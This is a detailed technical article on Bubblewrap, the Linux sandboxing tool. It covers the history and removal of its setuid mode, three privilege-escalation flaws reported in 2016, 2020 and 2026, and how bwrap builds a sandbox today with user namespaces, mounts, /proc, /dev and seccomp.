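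Bubblewrap reads the command line while it still holds the six capabilities. In a comment at this point, the developers warn that the code runs with high permissions, "so take lots of care". As a precaution, they limited the number of arguments to 9,000 because of an earlier attack that Project Zero had described, and they note in the comment that the number is a joke.

Bwrap keeps root's effective ID until it has created the namespaces, so that root owns the new user namespace. The kernel records the creator's effective ID as the owner of a user namespace, and a process outside with the owner's ID has every capability inside. If the user owned the namespace, the user's other processes could take over bwrap during setup by attaching to it with `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to read and alter another process.

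The first versions lacked this protection. In early 2016, Bubblewrap's code gave up root's user ID almost immediately and kept three capabilities, so it needed no separate fsuid. However, any user namespace it created belonged to the user. Larsson changed this in response to a vulnerability report. In a comment on Launchpad's *privilege escalation via ptrace (CVE-2016-8659)*, he wrote that from version 0.1.5 users should not be able to trace the setup code at all, even with `--unshare-user`.

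Setuid bwrap does not always need a user namespace, because it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host and can create the other kinds of namespace directly. It normally creates a user namespace only if the caller requests one. On Debian it could do so even when user namespaces were restricted, because the restriction applied only to unprivileged processes. RHEL 7 had a kernel parameter that disabled user namespaces entirely. With `--unshare-all`, bwrap checks for this parameter and continues without a user namespace if necessary.

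After it creates the namespaces, bwrap runs as two processes, one outside the sandbox and one inside. If there is a user namespace, the outer process writes the table that maps user IDs. The kernel requires root's fsuid for this, so the process switches its fsuid to 0 before writing, then switches back and checks that the change took effect. The outer process then drops all its privileges and waits for the sandbox to finish.

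The inner process waits until the table is ready, then fully takes on the user's ID and keeps only the six capabilities. This also lets bwrap bind directories from FUSE filesystems, which are supplied by ordinary programs. Such a filesystem normally refuses access to everyone except the user who mounted it, even root, so bwrap must work as that user.

### Requests over a socket

The inner process then builds the sandbox's directory tree from the caller's options, using two processes joined by a socket. One drops every capability and works through the options, while the other keeps the capabilities and waits for requests.

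If the caller passes `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, the unprivileged process checks that `/usr` on the host is a directory and creates an empty `usr` directory in the new tree. It cannot mount anything, so it sends the privileged process a message with the number for a bind mount, a read-only flag and the two paths. The privileged process performs the mount and sends back one byte, then the unprivileged process moves on to the next option. The unprivileged process makes directories, copies files and creates symbolic links itself.

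The privileged process accepts only a few kinds of request, apart from a final message that setup is done. Developers listed the reasons in a comment above the code that performs those requests.

| Request | Why the developers thought it safe |
|---|---|
| Bind mount a path | It changes only the sandbox's own mount namespace |
| Mount a new `/proc`, tmpfs, message-queue filesystem or terminal filesystem | They assumed this to be safe inside the sandbox's namespace |
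| Remount a path read-only | It only takes permissions away |
| Set the hostname | It is safe only if the sandbox has its own UTS namespace |

An administrator may have mounted something over a directory, which hides the files underneath. A non-recursive bind mount of the parent directory would omit that mount and expose the hidden files in the sandbox. Bwrap therefore always binds recursively, which also copies the mounts below the directory.

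Bwrap refuses `--hostname` without `--unshare-uts` when it reads the command line. The privileged process checks this again before setting the hostname, in case an attacker has taken over the unprivileged process and is sending forged requests. McVittie proposed the second check in October 2016, after the same vulnerability report that led to the root-owned namespace.

The privileged process also rejects unknown request numbers and messages that are too short. It does not check whether the user should have access to a path, and does not need to, because it looks up paths with the user's own file permissions and any mount it makes affects only the sandbox. McVittie also understood the requests to be harmless because they affected only the sandboxed processes.

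This separation protects against mistakes in the code that handles paths and file contents, but not in the code that reads the command line, which runs earlier with all six capabilities. That code is long, and an attacker controls all of its input.

When the tree is complete, bwrap detaches the host's tree, drops its remaining capabilities, installs the caller's seccomp filter and starts the program. Callers have to compile that filter themselves because, as McVittie (2024) explained in *Linux*, linking to libseccomp and compiling filters would have added a worrying amount of attackable code to a program that might be setuid root.

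### Small programs and lists of paths

The developers' main argument for trusting this code was that a small setuid program is easier to audit, which was also their reason for splitting it from xdg-app. Bubblewrap's main source file had 1,610 lines in 2016. Debian counts about 4,500 lines of C in the whole package for version 0.11.0, which is still small. Size is only a rough guide to safety, and researchers later found flaws in bwrap, but a small program gives reviewers less code to read.

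Walters also objected to how Firejail, the larger setuid tool in the README's comparison, handled files. Firejail let users name paths to keep visible in the sandbox and checked them against a list of permitted locations. Walters thought no such list could cover every case, because users can manipulate paths in many ways and administrators configure systems differently.

The danger he had in mind is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A program running as root might check that `/home/ann/music` is an acceptable path and then open it. If Ann replaces `music` with a symbolic link to `/root` between the two steps, the program opens `/root` with root's permissions. If the program opens files as Ann instead, the trick fails because the kernel checks her permissions at the moment of opening, and she cannot read `/root`.

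According to the README, accessing files as the invoking user "entirely closes" such attacks. This is true of races in which a user tries to use root's access to files. It doesn't help a caller that has its own rules about which of the user's files a sandbox may contain, which is why Flatpak later needed `--bind-fd`.

### What setuid mode could not offer

Setuid mode restricted several of bwrap's options. Only root could use `--cap-add`, which lets the confined program keep chosen capabilities, because it would have given an ordinary user real powers over the host. `--disable-userns` did not work at all.

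Making root the owner of new user namespaces imposed other limits. A developer could not attach a debugger from outside to a program in such a sandbox, because the kernel blocked this for the same reason that it protected the setup phase. The `--userns` option places a sandbox in an existing user namespace, but the developers did not support it in setuid mode. According to a comment in the source, allowing it would probably have been safe, but users could not access namespaces that root owned.

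According to Debian's documentation, the missing features break some Flatpak applications, including the Chromium browser, which does not work at all with a setuid bwrap. The documentation does not identify which missing feature is responsible, but `--userns` is a likely candidate, because a browser in Flatpak has to start further sandboxes for its page-rendering processes, and these may need to join a namespace that the first sandbox already uses.

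Debian 10 normally installed bwrap setuid root, so its users met this problem by default. An administrator who wanted to run Chromium from Flatpak had to let ordinary users create user namespaces and remove the setuid permission from bwrap, which exposed the system to the kernel flaws that Debian's default was meant to guard against.

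## What went wrong with setuid mode, and how was it removed?

In 2016, 2020 and 2026, researchers reported flaws that let an ordinary user become root through a setuid bwrap. None of them affected a bwrap that ran without privilege. By the time of the third report, most distributions had stopped installing bwrap setuid root. The developers removed the mode four months after that report.

### CVE-2016-8659: a setup process that the user could trace

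Sebastian Krahmer, who worked on security at SUSE, reported the first flaw on a public mailing list on 12 October 2016, calling it "a beautiful, easy to exploit, logical bug". It came from a process flag called dumpable, which affects whether the kernel saves a program's memory to a file when it crashes. The kernel also lets an ordinary user attach to a process with `ptrace` only if the flag is set. When a setuid program starts, the kernel clears the flag so that the user who started the program cannot read or alter it while it runs.

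Bwrap turned the dumpable flag back on near the start of the setup phase. According to a comment in the code, it needed the flag to open the file under `/proc` that holds the table of user IDs. Krahmer found this strange, since a setuid program should not have to change the flag. McVittie assumed that some kernel required it, but suggested that only a short-lived child process, which would write the table and exit, needed to be dumpable.

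The dumpable flag did little harm while bwrap still had its capabilities, because an ordinary process cannot attach to a more powerful one. But the process that handled the caller's options dropped its capabilities first, as a precaution. This made it an ordinary user process, still dumpable and still connected by a socket to the process that kept the capabilities. The user could attach to it and send the privileged process any request.

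The developers had meant even forged requests to be harmless, since they would affect only the sandboxed processes, and McVittie added that a user who could trace bwrap could trace those processes anyway. Krahmer agreed that forged mount requests would not achieve much, because bwrap had its own mount namespace. But in a sandbox without its own UTS namespace, the request to set the hostname changed the hostname of the whole machine, and Krahmer argued that an attacker could use this to run code as another user, including root. Bwrap checked for that namespace only when it read the command line, so a user who controlled the process afterwards could bypass the check.

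The next day the CVE team assigned the flaw an identifier, which covers the ability to attach to the process and does not mention the hostname. McVittie removed the hostname feature from Debian's package the same day as a stopgap. He restored it on 16 October, after the developers released a proper fix.

In that fix, bubblewrap's *Release 0.1.3 (fixes CVE-2016-8659)*, Larsson made the privileged process repeat the hostname check and limited the dumpable flag to the process that needed it. Version 0.1.5 added further protection by making root the owner of new user namespaces.

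Krahmer had not known whether any distribution installed bwrap with privileges, but Debian had done so since May 2016. Larsson (2016), in *Bubblewrap security errata*, told packagers that the Debian and Arch builds had been vulnerable and that the Ubuntu and Fedora builds had not. Walters (2016), in *bubblewrap 0.1.3 (fixes CVE-2016-8659)*, reported that the alpha version of Project Atomic's CentOS Atomic Host installed a privileged bwrap by default. The main version had only a private copy for rpm-ostree, which ran without privilege and was safe.

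In the release notes, the developers still defended the setuid design as a sensible option for distributions that did not want to open user namespaces to everyone. They expected bubblewrap to develop finer control over who could create user namespaces, for example by allowing logged-in users but not background services.

### CVE-2020-5291: setuid on a kernel that did not need it

The second flaw existed only in version 0.4.0, from late 2019, which let bwrap join existing namespaces as well as create new ones. According to bubblewrap's *Releases*, the feature did not work in setuid mode "at the moment". However, setuid bwrap still accepted one of the new options, `--userns2`, which moves the sandbox into a second user namespace after setup. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-5291*, this option could leave the setuid process running as root while the user could trace it.

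Stephen Röttger found the flaw, and the developers fixed it in version 0.4.1 in March 2020. Larsson made setuid bwrap reject `--userns2` and stopped bwrap from relying on its effective user ID to decide when to give up root's identity. The second change suggests how the flaw worked. A process sees its own user ID through its user namespace's ID mapping, so after bwrap joined another user namespace, the ID it read might not have shown that it was still root outside that namespace.

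An attacker also needed a kernel that let ordinary users create user namespaces. Bwrap didn't need to be setuid on such a kernel, but an administrator could easily leave it that way. For example, a Debian 10 user might enable these namespaces to run Chromium from Flatpak and forget to remove bwrap's setuid permission. Everything except some Flatpak features would still appear to work. But if the installed version was 0.4.0, which was available from the Debian 10 backports archive, any local user could become root.

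Bubblewrap's security policy gives this flaw as its example of a vulnerability in setuid mode, which was supposed to let users do only what they could do on a kernel with unprivileged user namespaces.

### The distributions switch

By then, distributions had started to drop the setuid permission. In September 2018, Iain Lane changed the package that Debian and Ubuntu share to stop installing bwrap setuid on Ubuntu, whose kernel already allowed unprivileged user namespaces. Red Hat made the change with RHEL 8, and Fedora had run bwrap without privilege since at least October 2016.

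In November 2018 Gentoo, a distribution whose users compile their own packages, instead added an option to build bwrap setuid and made it the default. Its package had previously forced bwrap to run without privilege. In *sys-apps/bubblewrap should support the setuid priv-mode*, kfm (2018), who had removed user namespaces from their kernel, asked for the option. They thought it ironic that a security tool should require a feature that exposes more of the kernel, and quoted Larsson, who had described the setuid helper as in many ways safer.

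Arch Linux ended up with two packages. Its main kernel allowed unprivileged user namespaces by July 2019, so its developers rebuilt bwrap without setuid support. But Arch also offers linux-hardened, a kernel with stricter security settings, which still restricted these namespaces. Eternal (2019), in *[bubblewrap] Incompatible with linux-hardened + flatpak*, reported that no Flatpak application would start on it any more. The developers had already decided against loosening the hardened kernel, so within two days they published a second package, `bubblewrap-suid`, for linux-hardened users.

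Debian took longer. Its developers planned to let ordinary users create user namespaces by default in Debian 11, and in December 2020 McVittie proposed in Debian's *Bug#977841* that bwrap should stop being setuid at the same time. He wanted to prevent vulnerabilities like CVE-2020-5291 and restore the Flatpak features that setuid mode disabled. The transition was difficult because someone might upgrade bubblewrap but keep an older kernel, or boot one to avoid a faulty driver, and then find that Flatpak had stopped working. McVittie did not expect Flatpak's users to know whether their kernel let them create user namespaces, and he was effectively the only person maintaining both packages.

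He went through four ways to handle it:

- ship a settings file that made older kernels allow unprivileged user namespaces too;
- split the package as Arch had, although choosing the right one regularly confused even Arch's users, whom the distribution expects to read its documentation;
- change bwrap's permissions at each boot to suit the running kernel, which meant writing to `/usr` and which he called horrible;
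- install a small setuid wrapper that dropped its privileges when it did not need them, which would leave a setuid program on every system for him to answer for.

McVittie preferred the settings file because it was the simplest and most robust option, and asked whether Debian's kernel and security teams would accept it. On 3 January 2021 McVittie (2021) released a package that included the file and no longer made bwrap setuid root. Installing a sandboxing tool now changed the security settings of the whole machine. On an older kernel, it let every user create user namespaces unless the administrator overrode the file. Debian dropped the file in March 2026, by which time the setting had been the kernel's default for years.

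### CVE-2026-41163: the same flag again

In April 2026 François Diakhaté reported a flaw in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, explained that a user could attach to a setuid bwrap with `ptrace`, take control of the unprivileged part of the setup phase and send the privileged part any requests they chose. Krahmer had reported nearly the same problem ten years earlier.

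The 2016 and 2026 flaws share a cause. In both, the setup process had dropped its capabilities but was dumpable and connected to a process that still had them. The two patches that McVittie (2026) carried in Debian's package show this. Before the fix, the function that dropped bwrap's privileges always finished by setting the dumpable flag, next to a comment that bwrap had no privileges left. That was true of the process itself, but a socket still connected it to the privileged one. Larsson's patch leaves the flag off for that process, and he added a comment that it "can still perform privileged operations" by request.

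The dumpable flag had come back because, without it, a process's files under `/proc` belong to root. Larsson noted that bwrap's longer-lived processes then could not use features that depend on those files, such as the check of which portals an application may use. Version 0.4.0 had already set the flag on the first process in a setuid sandbox, and the 2026 patch keeps it for that process and for the one that waits outside the sandbox.

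Larsson's protection from version 0.1.5 did not help much here because it relied on root owning the sandbox's user namespace, and setuid bwrap normally did not create one unless the caller asked. Without that namespace, only the dumpable flag kept the user out.

Version 0.11.0, from October 2024, added options for overlayfs. The developers did not allow these options in setuid mode, but the privileged process did not enforce the rule, so it accepted a forged request for an overlay mount. Bwrap had the same flaw with the hostname in 2016. Diakhaté's own patch adds the missing check to the privileged process. McVittie did not believe that versions before 0.11.0 were vulnerable. Users may have been able to trace the setup process in some of them, but they would have gained nothing because those versions had no overlay request to forge.

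| | CVE-2016-8659 | CVE-2020-5291 | CVE-2026-41163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Before 0.1.3 | 0.4.0 only | 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 |
| Required setup | bwrap setuid root or with file capabilities | bwrap setuid root and unprivileged user namespaces allowed | bwrap setuid root |
| Cause | Setup process dumpable; privileged process did not check hostname requests | `--userns2` left a traceable process running as root | Setup process dumpable; privileged process did not check overlay requests |
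| Fix | Flag set only where needed; hostname request checked | `--userns2` refused in setuid mode | Flag off during setup; overlay request refused in setuid mode |

Each of these flaws depended on a feature that the developers had added to bwrap's original design. Setting the hostname was a recent addition when Krahmer reported the first flaw, joining namespaces was new in 0.4.0, and overlay mounts were new in 0.11.0. The last two were not meant for setuid mode. With every new option, the developers had to remember to block it in setuid mode, both on the command line and in the privileged process, while fewer and fewer people used that mode.

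Few systems were at risk in 2026. McVittie named Arch's `bubblewrap-suid`, Gentoo's package when built with the setuid option, and any machine whose administrator had made bwrap setuid by hand. Arch's packagers had fixed their package by the day of his announcement. Gentoo's August advisory lists every version below 0.11.2 as affected, a broader range than in McVittie's announcement and NVD's *CVE-2026-41163*. It also states that no workaround is known, although removing the setuid permission avoids the flaw.

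### Refusal by default, then removal

Bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2*, a security release from April 2026, deprecated setuid mode and added a build option, `support_setuid`, that is off by default. With the option off, bwrap refuses to run if someone makes it setuid root. The developers recommended that distributions leave it off, partly because packagers could then ignore any future flaw that affected only setuid mode.

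In April, McVittie turned the option on in his first Debian package of 0.11.2 to give administrators who had made bwrap setuid time to change. He turned it off on 12 May.

In July he gave the maintainers' reasons on a Linux kernel security mailing list. Developers there were discussing a change to Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files, and one had used setuid bwrap as an example of a program the change should support. McVittie (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NNP_ON_EXEC* replied that setuid mode was about to disappear. It had been a necessary workaround when kernels gave bwrap no other way to do its job. Now that unprivileged user namespaces were widespread, the maintainers considered the risk of another path to root "unacceptably high".

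He also said that an administrator who installs a setuid program relies on its developers to make sure no user can create an insecure situation with it. Bwrap always sets no_new_privs for this reason. The maintainers no longer wanted that responsibility, and McVittie called this a large part of why they dropped the mode.

Version 0.12.0 removed the build option for setuid mode in August 2026. In the release notes, Bubblewrap's developers wrote that other changes in that version made setuid mode difficult to support, and that basically all modern distributions now supported unprivileged user namespaces "to some extent". If bwrap is setuid root, it now stops with the message "setuid use of bubblewrap is not supported".

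Some Debian 13 administrators had less warning of the change than they might have expected. In April, Debian's developers had announced that bwrap would refuse to run setuid in Debian 14, the next release. But version 0.12.0 also fixed an unrelated flaw in how bwrap follows symbolic links, so they shipped the whole new version to Debian 13 as a security update. According to Debian's *stable changelog* (2026), that update ended setuid support in Debian 13 as well.

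McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, stated that the same flaw affected all earlier versions. A distribution that wants to keep setuid mode must therefore itself adapt the fix to version 0.11.2 and maintain that code without the original developers.

### What users of hardened kernels lose

Some administrators still forbid ordinary users to create user namespaces. Before Bubblewrap 0.12.0, they could make bwrap setuid root, and most of Flatpak worked. Now neither Bubblewrap nor Flatpak works on their machines unless they allow user namespaces. According to Debian, web browsers cannot build their sandboxes on such machines either.

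A program that cannot start bwrap may keep running without a sandbox. In an October 2025 Arch forum post, *Recent Glycin sandboxing vs. unprivileged user namespaces*, flooklab (2025) described a machine with user namespaces turned off, where the image-loading library glycin kept decoding images without a sandbox and filled the logs with warnings about it. An update had made many packages depend on glycin, so whether bubblewrap worked now mattered even to users who had never chosen to use it. On this machine, turning off user namespaces as a precaution against kernel flaws had also removed glycin's protection against malicious images.

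Flooklab asked which was safer in general, a setuid bwrap with user namespaces off or an ordinary bwrap with them on. A forum member called seth preferred the setuid version. An administrator can make the kernel ignore setuid permissions on a whole filesystem, except for a few chosen programs. Debian's and Arch's switch for user namespaces allows them for every program or for none. Seth also thought that glycin's developers were asking people to weaken the whole system to protect against one kind of attack, even though data from a malicious image could still exploit the program that displayed it. Another member, progandy, suggested a small library that would confine image loaders with Landlock and seccomp filters, which need no user namespace.

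### Which risk is larger

Setuid mode is easiest to defend on a machine where nothing else needs user namespaces. With unprivileged user namespaces disabled, an attacker who gets into an ordinary account can't reach the kernel code that flaws like CVE-2016-3135 depend on. They can still attack bwrap, which is a few thousand lines of C, but few of its flaws would have helped them. CVE-2020-5291 did not work on such a machine because it needed those namespaces enabled. That leaves two flaws in ten years, one from 2016 and one from 2026, and the second affected only releases from about the eighteen months before its fix.

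Only two flaws are known, but others may have gone unnoticed. The 2026 flaw went unreported for about a year and a half, even though a public report had described its cause in 2016. Both were logic flaws, which an attacker can exploit without corrupting memory, so the extra memory protections that hardened kernels often add do not stop such attacks.

The best argument for user namespaces is that most machines already let unprivileged users create them, and browsers use them too. On those machines a setuid bwrap adds no protection, since an attacker can reach the same kernel code without it, and it adds a way to become root. CVE-2020-5291 was exploitable only on such machines. A bug in an unprivileged bwrap cannot by itself give the user root, because bwrap has no privileges that its user lacks. Such a bug can still harm the user, for instance by letting a sandboxed program escape, but it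 does not endanger the rest of the machine in the same way.

This settles the matter for the default installation of a general-purpose distribution, and the distributions had reached that conclusion before bubblewrap's developers did. The problem remains for people who keep unprivileged user namespaces disabled, because enabling them for Flatpak would expose more of the kernel to every program on the machine. On Ubuntu, AppArmor, a kernel module that applies rules to individual programs, grants full use of these namespaces only to programs whose profile permits it.

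Nobody has measured the two risks against each other, and a careful administrator could reasonably have chosen either option in 2016. By 2026 the setuid option had become worse. Its supporters had originally argued that several projects would share one small program and review it together. Once the large distributions had switched, few people still ran that code, its maintainers saw it as a burden, and each new feature could open a security hole in it. Debian's documentation still describes closing user namespaces to unprivileged users as a legitimate hardening measure, but it no longer recommends a setuid bwrap for systems that do so.

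## How does bubblewrap build a sandbox without privilege today?

Without setuid mode, a bwrap that an ordinary user starts has to rely on a user namespace. Take a user called Ann, whose user ID is 1000. She wants to run a project's tests without giving them access to her other files or the network:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
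      --bind /home/ann/project /home/ann/project \
      --proc /proc \
      --dev /dev \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
      -- make test
```

The tests can read the programs and libraries in `/usr` and write to the project. The symbolic links are there because most distributions now keep the contents of `/bin` and `/lib` inside `/usr`, while programs such as `make` still look for the shell at `/bin/sh`.

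The steps below follow bubblewrap's C source, which Larsson (2016) began, at around version 0.4.0. The 2024 source and Debian's *bubblewrap.c*, from version 0.11.1, have the same kinds of setup operation plus a few more, such as overlay mounts. Version 0.12.0 removed the setuid branches and changed how bwrap looks up paths.

### Reading the options

Bwrap sets no_new_privs and then reads the command line from left to right. It saves the filesystem options in order and carries them out later. Options such as `--unshare-pid` only set a switch, so they can come anywhere. One exception is `--share-net`, which must come after `--unshare-all` to cancel its network part. If it comes first, the sandbox has no network.

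Ann is not root, so bwrap turns on `--unshare-user` itself. It doesn't do this for root, and the confined program keeps all of root's capabilities unless the caller removes them with `--cap-drop`. The same command can therefore give a much weaker sandbox when root runs it, for example inside a container where everything runs as root. Without `--cap-drop`, the program would have CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which bwrap needs to build the sandbox, and could remount `/usr` as writable. According to a comment in the source, the image-building tool rpm-ostree relies on bwrap keeping root's capabilities.

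### One call for all the namespaces

Bwrap creates the sandbox's first process with `clone`, a system call that works like the usual `fork` but can also put the new process in new namespaces. For Ann's command, bwrap passes five flags:

- `CLONE_NEWNS` for the mount namespace, which bwrap always creates
- `CLONE_NEWUSER`, because Ann is not root
- `CLONE_NEWPID`, `CLONE_NEWIPC` and `CLONE_NEWNET`, for the three options she gave

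The kernel creates all of these namespaces or none. If Ann's system does not let ordinary users create user namespaces, the call fails and bwrap exits before running anything. Older versions then printed advice to install bwrap setuid root if the kernel lacked user namespaces. McVittie's changes to the Debian package show that version 0.12.0 no longer prints this advice.

If the call succeeds, there are two bwrap processes. The outer one stays on the host, has no capabilities, and waits to report how the command ended. The inner one is process number 1 in the new PID namespace and has every capability in the new user namespace. It waits for a signal from the outer process before it continues.

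The inner process first reduces its bounding set, the limit on the capabilities it could gain by starting another program. It then uses its CAP_NET_ADMIN to turn on the loopback device, which is off in a new network namespace. If this fails, bwrap exits.

### User and group IDs

The new user namespace does not yet have a table of IDs, so bwrap writes one to `/proc/self/uid_map`. Each line of this file has three numbers: the first ID inside the namespace, the first ID outside it, and how many consecutive IDs the line covers. If Ann had left out `--dev`, bwrap would write this line:

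```
1000 1000 1
```

ID 1000 inside the sandbox maps to ID 1000 outside, and no other ID is mapped. The kernel shows unmapped IDs as a placeholder, normally 65534, so `ls -l /usr/bin` inside the sandbox lists 65534 as the owner of files that belong to root.

Bwrap writes a similar line for groups, but first it has to write `deny` to `/proc/self/setgroups`. Inside the namespace, this permanently disables `setgroups`, the system call that changes a process's supplementary groups.

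The reason is that groups can take access away as well as give it. Suppose an administrator sets a file's permissions so that everyone can read it except members of the group `contractors`, and Ann is a member. If she could create a user namespace and use her capabilities there to leave the group, the kernel would let her read the file. Kernels before 3.19 allowed this (CVE-2014-8989). If bwrap finds no `setgroups` file, it assumes it is running on such a kernel and continues anyway.

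Bwrap cannot remove Ann from her groups either, so the tests keep the file access those groups give her. For example, if she belongs to the `docker` group and the caller binds Docker's socket into the sandbox, the tests can start containers with root's powers on the host.

### Two directories in a temporary root

The inner process has its own mount namespace, which is still a copy of the host's whole directory tree. Before changing it, bwrap resolves each bind source to its real path, following any symbolic links. It stops if a source does not exist, unless the caller used a variant such as `--ro-bind-try`, which skips missing sources.

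Bwrap then marks every mount in its copy as a "slave" of the host's. Mounts made in the sandbox then do not affect the host, but new mounts on the host can still appear in the sandbox. If Ann plugs in a disk and her desktop mounts it under a directory the sandbox includes, the disk appears in the sandbox too.

Next, bwrap mounts a tmpfs on `/tmp`. Almost any directory would work, but the developers chose `/tmp` because it always exists and no malicious user can replace it with a symbolic link. The host's own `/tmp` does not change. Inside the tmpfs, bwrap creates two directories, `newroot` and `oldroot`, and calls `pivot_root`. This system call makes the tmpfs the root of the directory tree and moves the host's tree to `/oldroot`. The empty `/newroot` will become the sandbox's root.

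Bwrap keeps the sandbox's root separate from the host's root so that a caller can mount something over the sandbox's `/` without hiding the host's files, which bwrap still needs for later mounts.

### Mounts in the order of the options

Bwrap then works through its list. For `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, it creates the directory `/newroot/usr` and bind-mounts `/oldroot/usr` onto it. In setuid mode, one process read the list and asked a privileged one to do each mount. Without setuid, a single process does both, because any privileges it has apply only within its user namespace.

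A new bind mount has the same properties as the original, so bwrap has to remount it to add restrictions. The remount makes the kernel ignore setuid permissions and device files on the mount, and `--ro-bind` also makes the mount read-only. If other filesystems are mounted below a bound directory such as `/usr`, bwrap remounts each one separately.

To mount the project, bwrap creates `/home` and `/home/ann` as empty directories in the tmpfs and binds only `project` inside `/home/ann`. Ann's SSH keys and the rest of her home directory don't exist in the sandbox. Neither does `/etc`, so a program that looks up her name in `/etc/passwd` won't find it.

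The tests can also create files in the sandbox's temporary `/` and `/home`. To prevent this, a caller can add `--remount-ro /` as the last filesystem option. It applies only to that one mount, so the project stays writable.

Suppose Ann also wants to hide a directory called `keys` inside the project. She can cover it with an empty tmpfs:

```
--bind /home/ann/project /home/ann/project \
--tmpfs /home/ann/project/keys
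```

With the options in this order, the tests find an empty `keys` directory. If Ann swaps the options, bwrap mounts the tmpfs first and then covers it with the whole project, including the real `keys`. Bwrap reports no error in either case, because both command lines are valid.

The first order can also leave a new directory on the host. By the time bwrap reaches `--tmpfs`, `/newroot/home/ann/project` is Ann's real project directory. If that directory has no `keys` subdirectory, bwrap creates one, and it remains after the sandbox ends.

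### Why `/proc` needs a PID namespace

Each `/proc` filesystem shows the processes of one PID namespace. According to the Linux man-pages, a process can mount a new one only if it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its PID namespace. Bwrap created both namespaces together, so it meets this condition.

Without `--unshare-pid`, the inner process is still in the host's PID namespace, where Ann has no special powers, so the kernel refuses the mount. Bwrap then binds the host's `/proc` instead, so `--proc` still works, but the confined program can see every process on the machine.

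In both cases, bwrap makes `/proc/sys`, `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, `/proc/irq` and `/proc/bus` read-only if they are writable. Writing to `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, for example, can shut down the machine. Ann can't write to any of them anyway, and the developers describe making them read-only as a precaution.

### Why `/dev` needs a second user namespace

A process in a user namespace can't create device files, because the kernel reserves that for the real root. For `--dev`, bwrap therefore mounts a tmpfs and binds six devices from the host into it: `null`, `zero`, `full`, `random`, `urandom` and `tty`. It also adds the usual links for standard input and output and an empty `/dev/shm`. The sandbox has no disks, cameras or graphics cards unless the caller binds them with `--dev-bind`.

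Many programs also need pseudo-terminals, which let one program act as the terminal of another. Linux provides them through the devpts filesystem, and bwrap mounts a new instance of it so that the sandbox cannot open Ann's other terminals. If bwrap's standard output is a terminal, bwrap makes that terminal available as `/dev/console`, since the confined program can already write to it.

The devpts mount fails unless the user namespace has an ID 0, root's number. Setuid bwrap could write a table with two lines, one for root and one for the user. Ann can map only her own ID, so with `--dev` bwrap makes her root in the first user namespace. When it has finished mounting, it creates a second user namespace inside the first, in which she has her usual number again:

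| User namespace | Line in `uid_map` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First | `0 1000 1` | ID 0 here is ID 1000 on the host |
| Second | `1000 0 1` | ID 1000 here is ID 0 in the first |

The tests run in the second namespace as user 1000, and when they open a file, the kernel uses both lines to translate that ID to Ann's ID on the host. The developers call this arrangement "a bit hacky" in a comment, but a useful side effect is that the first user namespace owns the sandbox's mounts, so even a process with every capability in the second could not change them.

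### Detaching the host

When the mounts are finished, the host's whole filesystem is still under `/oldroot`. Bwrap unmounts it with a flag that removes it from the directory tree at once, even if something there is in use. A second `pivot_root` makes `/newroot` the root, and bwrap unmounts the temporary tree that held both directories. After that, it creates the second user namespace.

This is stronger than `chroot`, which changes only where a process starts looking up paths and leaves the rest of the tree mounted. In Ann's sandbox, the host's tree is no longer in the mount namespace, so no path leads to it.

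A program normally inherits the open files of the program that started it. Bwrap closes the ones it used for its own options but passes any others on to the confined program. If the caller leaves a host directory open, the confined program can open files relative to it and go up from there to the host's `/`. Many programming languages mark open files to close automatically when a program starts another one, but a caller written in C has to mark them itself.

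The confined program also inherits environment variables, which often contain access tokens, and no namespace hides them. The caller has to remove them one at a time with `--unsetenv` or all at once with `--clearenv`, which is in the 2024 source but not in the older one.

### Starting the program

Bwrap now drops its capabilities and chooses a working directory. Without `--chdir`, it tries the directory where Ann ran the command, then her home directory, and finally `/`.

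Next, the inner process forks. The parent stays on as process 1, and the child becomes process 2 and runs `make test`. A finished process keeps its entry in the process table until its parent collects its exit status. If the parent has already ended, the kernel makes process 1 the new parent. `make` was not written to collect the exit statuses of processes it did not start, so bwrap stays on as process 1 to do this. A caller can pass `--as-pid-1` to run the command as process 1 instead.

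When `make` ends, process 1 passes `make`'s exit status to the outer process, which exits with the same status. If a signal killed `make`, bwrap returns 128 plus the signal's number, as bash does.

Process 1 keeps running until no other process is left in the sandbox. If the tests leave a server running in the background, Ann gets her prompt back, but the server continues inside the sandbox. With the option `--die-with-parent`, the kernel kills process 1 when the outer bwrap process ends, which ends every process in the PID namespace, including the server. The option also makes the outer process die if the program that started it does.

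As its last step before starting the program, bwrap installs any seccomp filters, which also apply to process 1. `--seccomp` takes one filter, and newer versions also have `--add-seccomp-fd`, which a caller can use several times. Each filter instruction is eight bytes long, so bwrap rejects data whose length is not a multiple of eight, but it does not check what the filter does.

Ann's command has no system call filter, so the tests can make any system call that an ordinary user can. They can create user namespaces and hold capabilities inside them. They could not use these capabilities to make `/usr` writable or uncover a hidden directory, because the kernel locks mount restrictions when it copies mounts into a less privileged namespace. But they could reach kernel code that has had flaws such as CVE-2016-3135. To prevent that, Ann could add `--unshare-user --disable-userns`, as Flatpak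 does.

### What each namespace cuts off

**Mounts.** The tests cannot open any host file that the caller did not mount. This includes the socket files that programs use to connect to services such as Docker or an SSH agent. Bwrap always creates a mount namespace, but a caller can undo most of its effect with `--bind / /`.

**Processes.** With `--unshare-pid`, the tests cannot see processes outside the sandbox or send them signals. Without it, they could kill any of Ann's programs, since the kernel checks only that the user ID matches. If the caller also used `--proc`, they could read the command lines of other processes, which sometimes contain passwords. They still could not read those programs' memory or attach a debugger, because the programs belong to the outer user namespace, where the tests have no capabilities. Cleaning up would also be harder, because `--die-with-parent` would kill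 `make` but not necessarily the processes it had started.

**IPC.** Programs find System V shared memory by number, not by path, so the mounts don't hide it. Without `--unshare-ipc`, the tests could attach to any segment that Ann's user ID may open. Some graphical programs use such segments to pass images to the display server. POSIX shared memory consists of files in `/dev/shm`, so `--dev` hides it even without `--unshare-ipc`.

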